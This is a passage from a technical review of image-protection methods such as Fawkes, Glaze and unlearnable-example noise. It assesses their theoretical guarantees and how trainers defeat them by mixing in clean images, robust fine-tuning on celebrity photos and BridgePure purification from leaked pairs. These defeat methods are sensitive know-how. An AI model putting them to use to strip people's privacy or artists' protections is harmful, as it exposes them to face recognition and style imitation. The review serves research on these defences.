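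It is also hard to raise $\eta$. With 1,000 samples, the publisher can't reliably bound any percentile above about the 99.5th, which keeps $\eta$ below roughly 1.3 times $\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ allows a larger $\eta$, but it also damages the sampled networks, so their accuracy may be low for reasons unrelated to the protection.

The certificate doesn't cover a trainer who uses a different kind of network, because the weights of one design don't correspond to those of another. Zhang, Xia and colleagues, a group that includes two of the certificate's authors, tested different networks on CIFAR-10 images with the specially designed noise. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 stayed at about 10% accuracy, but ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, reached over 75%, close to its 77.57% on clean images. The group acknowledges that the certified value may be far below what a trainer can achieve.

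### Bayes error

Even a perfect classifier makes mistakes if the same picture can carry different labels. Suppose that, of all the blurred pictures that look a certain way, 70% show cats and 30% show dogs. The best possible answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time. Averaged over all pictures, this unavoidable error is the Bayes error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[1 - \max_{c}\, p(y=c \mid x)\right]$$

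In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose deliberately raising the Bayes error. They reason that no training method can do well on protected images that are inherently ambiguous.

The true class probabilities for each image are unknown, so the publisher estimates them from the other images. Each of these is weighted by how close its ResNet-18 features are to those of the image in question, and a class's estimated probability is its share of the total weight. An image adds more to the estimated error when the images most similar to it come from a mix of classes than when they share its class. The publisher then changes all the images in small steps to raise the estimated error, and after each step clips any change that exceeds 8/255.

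Their main theorem is that, for a small enough step size, the estimated Bayes error of the protected images is at least as high as that of the originals:

$$\hat\beta_{D'} \ge \hat\beta_{D}$$

A corollary extends this to collections in which some images have to stay clean. Changing the others still doesn't lower the estimate for the whole collection.

This is a modest guarantee, since an estimate that stayed the same would satisfy it. A publisher could get the same guarantee by comparing the estimate before and after and keeping the better set of images. The proof also has a gap, because it relies on a lemma for smooth functions, whose slope changes gradually, while the estimate's slope can jump where the most likely class for an image changes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues show that the slope is bounded, which isn't enough, because a step past such a point can lower the estimate.

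A further theorem is meant to show that the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of images $n$ grows. Its error bound contains a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\sigma^{d}}$, where $\sigma$ is now the width of the neighbourhood and $d$ is the number of features. For ResNet-18, which produces 512 features, and a width of 0.5, this term becomes small only when $n$ exceeds about 10¹⁵⁴, ignoring constants. No dataset could hold that many images. A wider neighbourhood would shrink this term but increase another, which grows with $\sigma^2$.

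A more basic difficulty is that people can still tell what the protected pictures show. The Bayes error is the error of the best possible classifier, so it can't have risen much if a human viewer still gets the labels right. The rise in the experiments, from 0.0565 to 0.2453 on CIFAR-10, was in an estimate made within the features of one network.

A high Bayes error in the training data does not imply low accuracy on clean images. Suppose someone replaces 20% of the labels in a dataset with wrong ones chosen at random. Every classifier will then disagree with at least about 20% of the dataset's labels. But the true label is still the most common one for each kind of picture, so a network can learn it and do very well on a clean test. A low error does not guarantee high accuracy either, since the images in the separability results can be sorted perfectly by a simple rule, which gives them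 a very low error on this kind of measure, yet a network trained on them does badly on clean images.

The method works better than its theory. A ResNet-18 trained only on the protected CIFAR-10 images reached 28.12%, and four other networks reached between 18.14% and 30.54%. This is less damage than the strongest methods do. The more interesting result comes from a training set that was half clean and half protected:

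| Training images | Clean test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All of CIFAR-10, clean | 95.12 |
| Clean half only | 91.16 |
| Clean half plus Huang and colleagues' protected images | 92.51 |
| Clean half plus Bayes-error images | 69.68 |

Adding the older error-minimising images to the clean half improved the network slightly, as extra data would. Adding the new ones lowered accuracy by more than 20 points compared with leaving them out. Accuracy also fell on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in every mixture that Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried. This is probably because the noise moves images towards other classes in feature space, so they act like mislabelled examples and contradict the clean ones. The theorem doesn't predict this fall or its size.

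### Mutual information

Zhu, Miao and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on mutual information, which is meant to cover the cases that separability doesn't. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. The researchers compare the features that a network trained on protected images computes from a clean image and from its protected version. If the network has come to rely on the noise, the mutual information between the two sets of features should be low.

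Mutual information is hard to estimate for lists of hundreds of numbers, so they project the features onto single dimensions and average the results. These are some of their values for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Noise on the training images | Mutual information | Clean test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7122 | 94.45 |
| Random | 0.6747 | 94.11 |
| Error-minimising | 0.6400 | 24.17 |
| Error-maximising | 0.5871 | 11.21 |
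| Autoregressive | 0.5622 | 17.41 |
| Their own method, MI-UE | 0.4969 | 9.95 |

Every effective method lowers the information more than random noise does, and three other ways of estimating the information gave similar trends. But lost information is only loosely related to lost accuracy. Random noise lowers the information by 0.0375 and the network's accuracy by a third of a percentage point. Switching from random to error-minimising noise lowers the information by about the same amount again, but lowers accuracy by 70 points. Over the ten kinds of noise tested, the rank correlation between lost information and lost accuracy is 0.78. It falls to 0.57 without random noise and MI-UE, which was designed to reduce the information.

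Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed the mutual information directly, by penalising it while making the noise with the error-minimising method. The estimated mutual information fell from 0.6400 to 0.5336, and accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%.

Their first theorem explains how MI-UE works. It assumes that the features of the protected images in each class roughly follow a bell curve in many dimensions, with covariance $\Sigma_Y$, a measure of how widely they scatter. The mutual information is then at most

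$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_Y\left[\log \det \Sigma_Y\right]$$

plus some further terms. So a publisher can lower this limit by packing the features of each class tightly together, and MI-UE adjusts the noise to do that while keeping different classes apart. Zhu, Miao and colleagues treat the further terms as constant, on the grounds that the noise generator and the training method are fixed. But the publisher reduces the scatter by changing the noise, so these terms may change too.

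The second theorem connects the information to accuracy. It assumes bell-shaped features again, and also that the protected features equal the clean ones plus a random shift. With $R_D$ for the error on clean images and $R_{D'}$ for the error on protected ones, it states

$$R_D \;\le\; R_{D'} - 4I(Z,Z') + 4H(Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(Z,Z'),$$

where $I(Z,Z')$ is the mutual information between clean and protected features, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $d(Z,Z')$ measures how far apart the two sets of features are.

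This is an upper bound on the error, but a publisher needs a lower bound. Reducing the mutual information raises the upper bound, but an error of 5% still satisfies it. The bound is also very high. For ten equally common classes, $4H(Y)$ is about 9.2, and an error rate can't exceed 1. The mutual information would have to be above 2 before the bound excluded any error rate. The measured values are around 0.5 to 0.7, although these are averages over single dimensions, and the full mutual information may be larger.

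### Trainers who hold clean images or alter the protected ones

One theorem does cover a trainer who alters the images. Zhu, Yu and Gao proved that a publisher can prepare for adversarial training, in which the trainer changes each image value by up to $\eta$ to raise the loss. Suppose that adding sign patterns of size $\epsilon$ makes the dataset separable by a classifier that uses the patterns as its weights. If the publisher enlarges the patterns to $\epsilon + \eta$, the same classifier still labels every image correctly after any change of up to $\eta$. The extra noise has the same sign as the pattern at every position, so the trainer's change can at most cancel the extra noise.

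Withstanding changes to the images requires a more visible perturbation. If 8/255 is enough for separability, as it practically was on CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 16/255 is needed to withstand changes of 8/255. The theorem shows only that a shortcut survives and, like the first theorem, does not show that the network will depend on it. It also covers only changes that stay within the limit at every value. JPEG compression can change individual values by much more, and in Zhu, Miao and colleagues' tests it restored accuracy to over 80% for MI-UE and for each of the other methods they tried it on.

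These results are harder to apply when the trainer has clean images. The separability theorems assume that every training image carries the noise, and a classifier that relies only on the noise has no basis for classifying a clean image. The learnability certificate doesn't depend on how the trainer arrived at the weights, so in principle it still applies. In practice, the trainer can use the clean images to search for the networks that random sampling misses.

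Only the Bayes-error corollary explicitly includes clean images, and it holds for any number of them short of the whole collection. But it limits the estimate, not the accuracy. That estimate depends on the clean images, so the publisher needs to have them while making the noise. A publisher can't meet this condition for pictures that leak later or that the trainer collects elsewhere. Zhang, Sun and colleagues define the problem so that the trainer may add other data, but not the clean originals of the protected images.

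Any theorem guaranteeing low accuracy would have to assume that the trainer has few clean images or can't tell which ones they are. A trainer with plenty of clean images who can pick them out, for example by sorting photos by date, could train on those alone.

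## Training on a mixture of protected and clean images

A trainer who can't tell protected images from clean ones can still train on all of them in the ordinary way, and the clean images will dilute the protected ones. This takes no planning, since a scraped collection will usually be a mixture already.

Huang and colleagues tested dilution on CIFAR-10. They protected a random 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the 50,000 training images, left the rest clean, and trained a new ResNet-18 on the whole set. For each mixture they also trained a network on the clean part alone. These are the clean test accuracies in per cent:

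| Share protected | Clean images left | Clean part alone | Mixture, sample-wise noise | Mixture, class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40,000 | 93.75 | 94.38 | 94.24 |
| 40% | 30,000 | 92.56 | 93.10 | 92.99 |
| 60% | 20,000 | 89.77 | 91.90 | 91.10 |
| 80% | 10,000 | 84.30 | 86.85 | 87.23 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 19.93 | 16.42 |

With no protected images at all, accuracy was 94.95%.

A fairly small share of clean images is enough to restore much of the trained model's accuracy. With sample-wise noise, accuracy is 19.93% when every image carries the noise and 86.85% when one in five is clean. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) reports the same pattern for six kinds of noise, with accuracy ranging from 70.37% to 82.47% when 90% of CIFAR-10 was protected.

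The shortcut account explains this, because the protected images have little further influence on the parameters once the noise has brought their loss close to zero. The clean images have no noise, so the network can reduce their loss only by learning what they show. They probably account for most of the later learning, even when they make up only a fifth of the collection.

The network seems to learn the noise as well. Evidence comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues tested whether class-wise noise could serve as a backdoor. They trained networks on partly protected data, added the noise of a wrong class to clean test images, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. With error-minimising noise on 80% of the training images, it switched roughly three-quarters of the time. Yet a network trained on such a mixture classifies 87.23% of clean test images correctly.

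Mixing different kinds of noise helps the trainer much less than adding clean images. When Huang and colleagues gave each image one of two class-wise patterns at random, as if users had protected their pictures separately, accuracy rose only from 16.42% to 25.41%.

### What the protected images still contribute

An accuracy of 86.85% might suggest that the trainer learned a great deal from the protected images, but most of it came from the clean ones. The 10,000 clean images give 84.30% on their own, so adding 40,000 protected images raises accuracy by 2.55 points. If those 40,000 images had been clean, they would have raised it by 10.65 points. The protected images therefore supply about a quarter of the possible gain:

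$$\frac{86.85-84.30}{94.95-84.30}=\frac{2.55}{10.65}\approx 0.24$$

On this scale, 0 means the protected images did not help the model, and 1 means they were as useful as clean ones. A negative value means they made the model worse.

Protection reduced each image's usefulness by more than this fraction suggests, because extra images help less as a collection grows. Training on 20,000 clean images gives 89.77%, so reaching 86.85% would take roughly 14,000 or 15,000. The 40,000 protected images therefore helped about as much as 4,000 or 5,000 additional clean ones.

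Papers on unlearnable data often don't distinguish between two goals. A publisher may want to ruin the trainer's model, as a social media firm might if the trainer is a rival. Or it may only want its own images to contribute nothing to the model, like a photographer who doesn't want to supply free training data but may not care how good the model is.

Mixing in clean images defeats the first goal, because the trainer gets a model about as good as one trained on the clean images alone. The second goal is still largely met, because the protected images add little. The accuracy of a model trained on the mixture is enough to judge the first goal, but judging the second also requires the accuracy of a model trained on only the clean images in that mixture.

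Some noise can lower accuracy even when protected images are mixed with clean ones. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation*, training on the mixture gave much lower accuracy than training on the clean half alone, so adding clean images did not fully defeat the first goal.

For the other mixtures with sample-wise noise, the same calculation gives 41% of the possible gain at 60% protected, 23% at 40% protected, and 52% at 20% protected. The last two figures are not very reliable. At 20% protected, the possible gain is only 1.20 points, so a chance difference of half a point between training runs would change the percentage substantially.

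### Partial protection in the 2026 papers

Two papers repeat this experiment with newer noise and compare each mixture with its clean part alone. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider a trainer who starts from a network already trained on ImageNet. Their method, BAIT, ties the noise to wrong labels. In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) train networks from scratch. Their method, also called FUSE, spreads the noise over the coarse structure and fine detail of a picture.

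The table gives their results for ResNet-18 when 80% of CIFAR-10 is protected. The percentages in brackets are shares of the possible gain, calculated as above.

| Training images | Pretrained network (Li and colleagues) | Trained from scratch (Cai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | 84.10 | 94.66 |
| Clean fifth alone | 73.88 | 84.30 |
| Clean fifth plus error-minimising noise | 80.52 (65%) | 87.23 (28%) |
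| Clean fifth plus transferable noise (TUE) | 83.03 (90%) | 86.62 (22%) |
| Clean fifth plus artificial patterns (LSP) | 77.97 (40%) | 86.29 (19%) |
| Clean fifth plus game-theoretic noise (GUE) | 78.18 (42%) | 83.99 (−3%) |
| Clean fifth plus BAIT | 74.95 (10%) | – |
| Clean fifth plus FUSE | – | 84.66 (3%) |

When training starts from scratch, the protected images contribute little, as they did in 2021. With a pretrained network, most of the older methods fail at the second goal too, and images with TUE noise are almost as useful as clean ones. The pretrained network reached 82.72% accuracy when trained only on TUE images, so dilution by clean images is not the main reason.

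Li and colleagues conclude that models gain little from the protected images in a mixture. That is true of BAIT in this table, but not of TUE, whose images added 9.15 of a possible 10.22 points. BAIT also protects less well when clean images are scarcer. With 90% of the images protected, its images added 4.31 of a possible 16.53 points, about a quarter.

A method's result on a fully protected dataset is a poor guide to how much its protected images contribute to a mixture. With the pretrained network, GUE noise on every image cut accuracy to 23.17%, while LSP noise cut it only to 54.20%. But in the mixture, images with either kind of noise supplied about 40% of the possible gain. A publisher with the second goal therefore can't choose a method by its result on a fully protected dataset.

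Cai and colleagues probably copied some of their comparison figures instead of training new networks. At 20, 40, 60 and 80% protected, their figures for the clean part match those of Huang and colleagues to the second decimal place, and their figures for error-minimising noise are identical to the class-wise results from 2021. If they copied these numbers, the 84.66% for FUSE and the 84.30% for the clean part come from different training set-ups, and the gap of 0.36 points means very little. Five of their mixtures with 10% protected images also score above 95%, higher than their own result for clean data. FUSE images do seem to contribute little, but the table can't show whether they contribute less than GUE images.

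Cai and colleagues also tested a trainer who removes the fine detail from all the images before training. When 80% of the images were protected, adding those with error-minimising noise to the clean ones raised accuracy from 77.30% to 83.93%, about half the possible gain, while adding FUSE images raised it to 79.38%. The accuracies for clean images alone look too low in this test, since they imply that leaving out a tenth of the images lowers accuracy by five points. The protected images therefore probably contribute less than these results suggest, but the second goal clearly becomes harder when the trainer processes the images first.

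### Protecting a whole class or a whole person

In these mixtures the protected images were spread at random over the ten classes, so every class kept some clean images. The outcome is very different when one entire class is protected. Huang and colleagues protected all the bird images in CIFAR-10 and no others, which is only 10% of the training set. Protecting that many images would hardly matter if they were spread over all the classes. But with class-wise noise, the network assigned almost all clean test images of birds to other classes. Sample-wise noise caused fewer of these errors. When Cai and colleagues repeated the test with FUSE, accuracy on birds fell to nearly zero.

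Accuracy on the other nine classes barely fell in either study. The network misclassified birds but seldom labeled other images as birds. In another test, Huang and colleagues protected the airplanes, cars, ships and trucks with noise they had made from ImageNet pictures, and accuracy on the six animal classes was unaffected.

The clean pictures of cats and trucks don't help the network learn what a bird looks like, because it can classify cats and trucks without bird features and can identify every bird in the training set by the noise. Learning a class therefore depends on the share of clean images within that class, and even a very high share across the whole dataset may not help.

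Clean images of related things may temporarily help a network learn a protected class. Huang and colleagues added protected images of ships to the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Early in training, the network recognised about 60% of clean ships, perhaps because ships share features with some other classes, but it later lost this ability. A trainer would need some clean images of ships to know when to stop.

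A person may come closer to controlling all the pictures of their own face than anyone could to controlling all the pictures of birds. In Huang and colleagues' face experiment, the 50 protected people were less than half a per cent of the people in the WebFace training set, yet the classifier recognised them only 16% of the time, against 86% for the others. Huang and colleagues made the noise with photos of 100 people from a separate collection, so users wouldn't need access to the trainer's data.

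The result was weaker for face verification, which compares two photos. The network was only somewhat worse at verifying the 50 protected people than the others. Spoiling verification requires ruining the trainer's whole feature extractor, and mixing in clean photos prevents that. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which clean photos of 2,622 people were enough to train a high-quality extractor. That is about a quarter of the people in WebFace, so verification might still work well even if the other three-quarters protected every photo.

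### Leaked photos of one person

None of those 50 people had a clean photo in the training set. Few real people could keep all their clean photos out, because friends, employers and newspapers also post pictures of them. Shan and colleagues advise Fawkes users to remove their name from photos that others have posted, since a trainer needs to know whom a photo shows. They add that a trainer might work out the missing names by comparing lists of friends.

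They also measured what happens when some clean photos leak. The trainer had protected and clean photos of one user, couldn't tell them apart, and trained a classifier on both. The protection rate is the share of new, clean photos of the user that the classifier identifies as someone else. It was 100% without a leak and fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's photos were clean. The training set averaged about 110 photos per person, so 15% is 16 or 17 photos. The test even favoured the user, because Fawkes made the perturbations with the same feature extractor that the trainer used.

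A classifier trained only on photos protected by Fawkes associates the user's name with the wrong features. If it also trains on leaked clean photos, it can associate the name with the right features too. The protected photos do little to prevent this because they are labeled with the same name as the clean ones but have very different features.

A photo protected with a tool that the trainer has overcome can work like a leaked clean photo. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this with two versions of Fawkes and a feature extractor that the newer version was designed to fool. The error rate was 100% when a user protected every photo with the newer version, but only 6% when half of the photos had the older protection, which this extractor resisted.

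### Decoy accounts

To limit the damage from a leak, Shan and colleagues proposed that the user open a second account under another name, a false identity known as a Sybil, and post altered photos of a different face there. The photos can come from public sources, a friend or an image generator. Fawkes alters each one so that its features resemble those of a clean photo of the user, although people still see the other face.

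Suppose Alice opens a decoy account under the name Carol. The trainer collects a few leaked photos of Alice labeled with her own name, and many decoys with nearly the same features labeled Carol. The classifier has to draw a boundary between the two labels, and a new photo of Alice will often fall on Carol's side.

In the test, the user posted one decoy for each protected photo. The protection rate stayed above 87% as long as clean photos made up less than 31% of the user's photos in the trainer's collection. Posting two decoys for each photo improved the rate by 5.5%. These results assume that the user knows which feature extractor the trainer has. When Shan and colleagues designed the decoys to work against four possible extractors at once, the average rate stayed above 65%.

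Users can't protect a photo by perturbing it after it has leaked, but they can still add decoys if the trainer is still collecting images. Decoys depend on the trainer not linking the decoy account to the user's own, and Shan and colleagues consider such linking impractical for large numbers of people. If the decoy account is in a real friend's name, a system could also mistake the user for that friend in photos, so an invented person would be safer.

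### A single clean photo

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a much smaller leak can be enough to defeat Fawkes and LowKey. In their test, both failed when a user left just one photo unprotected. People in the dataset had about 66 training photos on average, so one photo is roughly 1.5% of a person's training photos.

Much of the difference from the 15% in the Fawkes test probably comes from how the system identifies people. Shan and colleagues' trainer built a classifier, whereas Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used nearest-neighbour matching, which returns the name on the gallery photo with the closest features. If gallery photo $x_i$ has features $g(x_i)$ and name $y_i$, the answer for a new photo $x$ is

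$$\hat{y}=y_j,\qquad j=\arg\min_i \|g(x)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

Suppose a face recognition system labels a new picture with the name of the person in the photo whose features are closest to it. For a new picture of Alice, her protected photos are at a distance of 1.4 and the closest photo of a stranger is at 0.9, so the system returns the stranger's name and the protection works. If one clean photo of Alice is at 0.6, the system returns Alice's name, no matter how many protected photos she has. Giving the trainer many more protected photos, as the Fawkes team recommended, therefore can't help against this kind of system.

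A classifier that adds one trained layer to a fixed feature extractor is easier to mislead than nearest-neighbour matching, because that layer has to fit all of a person's photos with a single set of weights. Without leaked clean images, such classifiers had error rates of at least 93% on protected users, compared with 73 to 77% for nearest-neighbour matching. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider nearest-neighbour matching more typical of large face recognition systems, which don't have a fixed list of people.

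One clean photo won't always identify a person. It has to be closer to the new picture than any stranger's photo is, and a difference in age, angle or lighting can prevent that. The dataset also had only 530 people, and in a collection of millions a stranger's photo will more often be closer. But the test counted only the first match as a success, and the police might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates that includes the right person.

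Decoys can work against nearest-neighbour matching if they are closer to the new picture than the clean photo is. *FoggySight* (2020), by Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, describes a scheme in which volunteers supply the decoys by altering their own photos so that the features lie close to those of the protected person's clean photos. A search for that person then returns the volunteers' names. The volunteers gain very little privacy, so the scheme depends on their goodwill.

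Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider both kinds of decoy futile for anyone whose clean photos are already online, since the trainer can limit the search to photos from before the tools existed. They add that people who post both protected and clean photos may unintentionally train a feature extractor to ignore the perturbations. A trainer can do this deliberately with matched pairs of protected and clean photos.

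## Leaked images combined with access to the protection tool

A leaked clean image is much more useful to a trainer who can also run the protection tool than to one who can only mix it with protected images as another training example. Running the clean image $x$ through the tool $\mathcal{P}$ gives a matched pair, $(x, \mathcal{P}(x))$, and the difference between the two is exactly what the tool added.

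Suppose a photographer has published 2,000 protected pictures, and ten of her other pictures are still on an old blog without protection. If a trainer adds those ten to the training set, they make up about half a per cent of it and will probably change little. But the trainer can also run them through the protection tool to get ten before-and-after examples of what she did to the other 2,000, without needing the originals of those 2,000.

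### Protecting the test photos as well

An early use of tool access was to protect the photos that the trainer wants to recognise. Fawkes relies on a mismatch between the training photos, whose features it has shifted, and new photos, whose features it hasn't. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Oriole*, removed the mismatch by shifting the new photo too:

1. The trainer takes leaked clean photos of the user and makes 20 protected copies of each. Every copy moves the features towards a different target person, chosen because that person looks very unlike the user to the feature extractor. Fawkes has a public set of 18,947 such targets.
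2. The trainer adds these copies to a large collection of other people's faces, labels them all with the user's name, and trains a classifier.
3. When a new clean photo of the user arrives, the trainer runs it through Fawkes and gives the protected version to the classifier.

Fawkes moves the new photo towards one of the distant targets, and the classifier has already learned that the areas around those targets belong to the user.

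In the main test, the trainer had 50 leaked photos of one person and tried to recognise 50 other photos of them. A classifier whose training data included the VGGFace2 collection recognised 12.0% of these with Fawkes alone and 87.5% with Oriole. Across four combinations of face collection and network, accuracy was between 11.1% and 21.4% with Fawkes alone and between 71.4% and 87.5% with Oriole. Making more copies of each photo helped, up to about 20 copies. Oriole also did better when Fawkes made larger changes, so choosing stronger protection would have helped the trainer.

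These results are for a leak ratio of 1, meaning that the trainer used all the leaked photos. Accuracy at least tripled as the ratio rose from 0.1 to 1, so it can't have been much above 29% at a ratio of 0.1.

This is weaker evidence against Fawkes than it looks. Ordinary recognition, trained and tested on clean photos, reached 96.4% to 98.2% accuracy on the same four combinations. A trainer with 50 clean photos of someone could therefore have trained on them directly and done better than Oriole. With nearest-neighbour matching, even one clean photo can be enough to recognise a person.

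Oriole may have an advantage when the user has opened decoy accounts. Decoys lie close to the user's clean photos in feature space, and Chen and colleagues argue, without testing it, that decoys can't confuse a classifier that only ever sees protected versions of the user. The attack might even work without a leak, a more serious weakness than the one the experiment demonstrates, if the trainer's copy of Fawkes happened to move a new photo towards the same target as the user's published photos.

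### Teaching a network to ignore the perturbation

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used pairs from other people, so their method doesn't require a leaked photo of the protected person at all. They took FaceScrub, a set of over 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities, and treated half of the celebrities as public data. They ran those people's photos through Fawkes and LowKey, and then fine-tuned an existing feature extractor $g$ on both versions. During fine-tuning they attached a simple classifier $h$ to the extractor and trained the two together to name the person $y$ in each photo:

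$$\min_{g,h}\; \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(h(g(x)),y\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(h(g(\mathcal{P}(x))),y\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the loss on the clean photo and the second is the loss on its protected version. To make both small, the extractor has to give the two versions similar features, so it has to rely on parts of a face that the tool doesn't disturb. Afterwards they discarded the classifier and used the extractor for nearest-neighbour matching.

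Before fine-tuning, the system misidentified protected users 55 to 77% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected users. After fine-tuning, the error rate for protected users was no higher than for the average user. These figures are averages over 20 people, who each protected all their training photos at the tool's strongest setting. The extractor also resisted protection on PubFig, a different set of faces, so it had not simply memorised FaceScrub.

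Resisting the tools did not have to reduce accuracy for everybody else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues combined the fine-tuned extractor with MagFace, a more accurate model, in the two-model design described earlier. The combined system resisted the tools and matched or exceeded MagFace's accuracy, and fewer than 2% of clean photos went through both models.

This is probably the most damaging result about tool access for faces. Someone who has kept every clean photo of themselves off the internet gains nothing by it if the trainer can practise on photos of celebrities. The test favours the trainer in some ways, because the photos came from a curated collection, only one person at a time used protection, and the trainer knew which tools to prepare for. A new tool would require more fine-tuning, but the trainer can do that after collecting the photos. The test also favours the user in one way,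 because the photos were already aligned and of a fixed size, so the perturbation didn't have to survive the unknown processing a real system applies first.

Robust training seemed to work less well against protected art. When Shan and colleagues tested it as a countermeasure to Glaze in 2023, they found that it greatly degraded the imitations. Imitating brushwork requires the kind of fine detail that a face recognition system can do without.

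### Learning to remove the perturbation

A trainer can avoid that trade-off by cleaning the images first and leaving the training unchanged. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one that certified learnability) trains a network to turn protected images back into clean ones. It assumes that the trainer has many protected images, a few clean ones of the same kind, and a copy of the protection tool that it can run but not inspect. The clean images might be photos that others took at a party, pictures of paintings in a gallery, or anything the publisher posted before using the tool.

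Their network is a diffusion bridge, a model that learns to turn one picture into another through many small steps. Here it turns the protected image into the clean one. An ordinary diffusion model, the kind behind most image generators, starts from random noise instead.

To train it, the trainer takes a matched pair and calls the clean image $x_0$ and the protected image $x_T$. It picks a random time $t$ between 0 and $T$ and computes $x_t$, a noisy blend of the two images that is closer to the clean one when $t$ is small. The network receives the blend, the protected image and the time. It has to predict the direction in which the blend should move to become a more likely point on the path between the two images. The trainer knows both ends of the path, so it can calculate the right answer and penalise the difference:

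$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(t)\,\big\|\,s_\theta(x_t,x_T,t)-\nabla_{x_t}\log q(x_t\mid x_0,x_T)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the network's prediction, the term after the minus sign is the correct direction, and $\lambda(t)$ weights each time $t$. The correct direction depends on the clean image, which the network never receives. The network can therefore predict the direction well only by learning to infer the clean image from the protected one, which amounts to learning what the tool does.

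To purify a new image, the trainer starts with it at the protected end and follows the network's directions back towards the clean end in 40 steps. In one example, the protection alters a single pixel in a picture of a horse, and a white spot on the horse's chest fades away over the steps.

Because the network uses the protected image at every step, it keeps most of the detail. On CIFAR-10, the purified images were closer to the originals than the protected images were. Other purifiers, which work without pairs, made the images less like the originals.

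### What a pair is worth compared with a clean image

Wang and colleagues protected 40,000 CIFAR-10 images with each of nine methods and took the matched pairs from the other 10,000. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the purified images. For comparison, they mixed the same number of clean images into the protected set without purifying anything. These are the clean test accuracies in per cent, averaged over the nine methods:

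| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected images only | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| Protected, plus 500 clean images | 49.3 | 24.0 |
| Purified with 500 pairs | 91.9 | 70.3 |
| Protected, plus 4,000 clean images | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| Purified with 4,000 pairs | 93.7 | 73.4 |
| The same images, never protected | 94.0 | 74.3 |

On both datasets, 500 pairs led to much higher accuracy than 4,000 clean images in a mixture. The classifier reached that accuracy when trained on purified images alone, with no clean images added. Purification therefore makes the publisher's own images almost as useful as if they had never been protected, which mixing does not do. The protection then fails even for a publisher who only wants its images to contribute nothing to training.

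The trainer sometimes needs far fewer pairs. Against LSP, which adds artificial patterns, 100 pairs brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 93%. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, 100 pairs (about one per class) brought accuracy to 50%, and 200 pairs brought it to 69%.

A trainer may care about only some of the classes. When Wang and colleagues took pairs from just 10 or 20 of the CIFAR-100 classes, five pairs per class raised accuracy on those classes above what training on clean data gives. The comparison is probably a little unfair. If the other classes still carry the noise, the network may tend to assign any clean test image to one of the purified classes, which would inflate accuracy on those classes.

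The figures also slightly favor the method, because Wang and colleagues tried four settings of it on the two CIFAR datasets and reported the best one. A real trainer would have to hold back some clean images to find the best setting. Still, most of the gaps in the table are much too large to be explained by picking the best of four settings.

The attack requires modest computing power. Training the bridge took about a day on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and purifying a batch of 64 ImageNet pictures took 138 seconds, or about two seconds each. At that rate, one processor would need 68 years to purify a billion pictures, but a company with a thousand processors could finish in under a month. To make scraping unprofitable, defenders would have to make purification much more expensive than this.

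### Faces and paintings

The results were similar for larger images. On 100 classes of ImageNet, error-minimising noise reduced accuracy from 66.18% to 6.83%, and purification with 500 pairs restored it to 65.89%.

For faces, Wang and colleagues used the 100 people with the most photos in WebFace and protected 25,000 of their photos. A classifier trained on clean photos recognised 87.84% of new ones, while one trained on protected photos recognised at most 3.24%. With 500 pairs of clean photos and their protected copies, about five per person, accuracy reached 87.80% against error-minimising noise and 82.48% against error-maximising noise.

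These pairs showed the same people whose photos the trainer wanted to purify. A trainer with five clean photos of each person could already recognise many of them by nearest-neighbour matching, so purification adds less here than one would think from the numbers. The fine-tuned extractor is a bigger threat to people with no clean photos online.

The style test needed the smallest leak. Stanislav Voloshin, an artist who posts as @nulevoy, agreed to let Wang and colleagues use his work. They protected 20 of his paintings with Glaze 2.1 on its high setting, and separately with Mist. They assumed that five or ten of his other paintings had leaked, ran those through the same tools, and trained the bridge on 1,000 pairs of clean and protected crops. They then used the bridge to purify the 20 protected paintings, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on the results, and prompted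 it for images in his style, such as a piano or a golden apple.

Without purification, the generator's pictures were full of irregular patterns after Glaze and block-like marks after Mist. BridgePure removed both, even with only five leaked paintings. Three purifiers that work without pairs left some visible traces, and the best of them smoothed out sharp brushstrokes that BridgePure kept.

This is good evidence that the protection was removed, but weaker evidence about imitation, because Wang and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and used only one artist's work. The Glaze team had asked artists whether an imitation succeeded, which is closer to what an artist wants to know.

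The leaked paintings may not have to be by the artist whose work is protected. A bridge trained on pairs made from Claude Monet's paintings removed both kinds of protection from Voloshin's. Monet's paintings are easy to find, so an artist could keep every original offline and still be exposed. Training on pairs made with Mist also worked well against Glaze, and training on pairs made with Glaze removed most of the effect of Mist.

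Others have trained removers on the output of these tools. *GLEAN* (2024) describes one trained on Glaze 2.1 output, and *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the remover for Glaze and Nightshade mentioned earlier.

### Where pairs work less well

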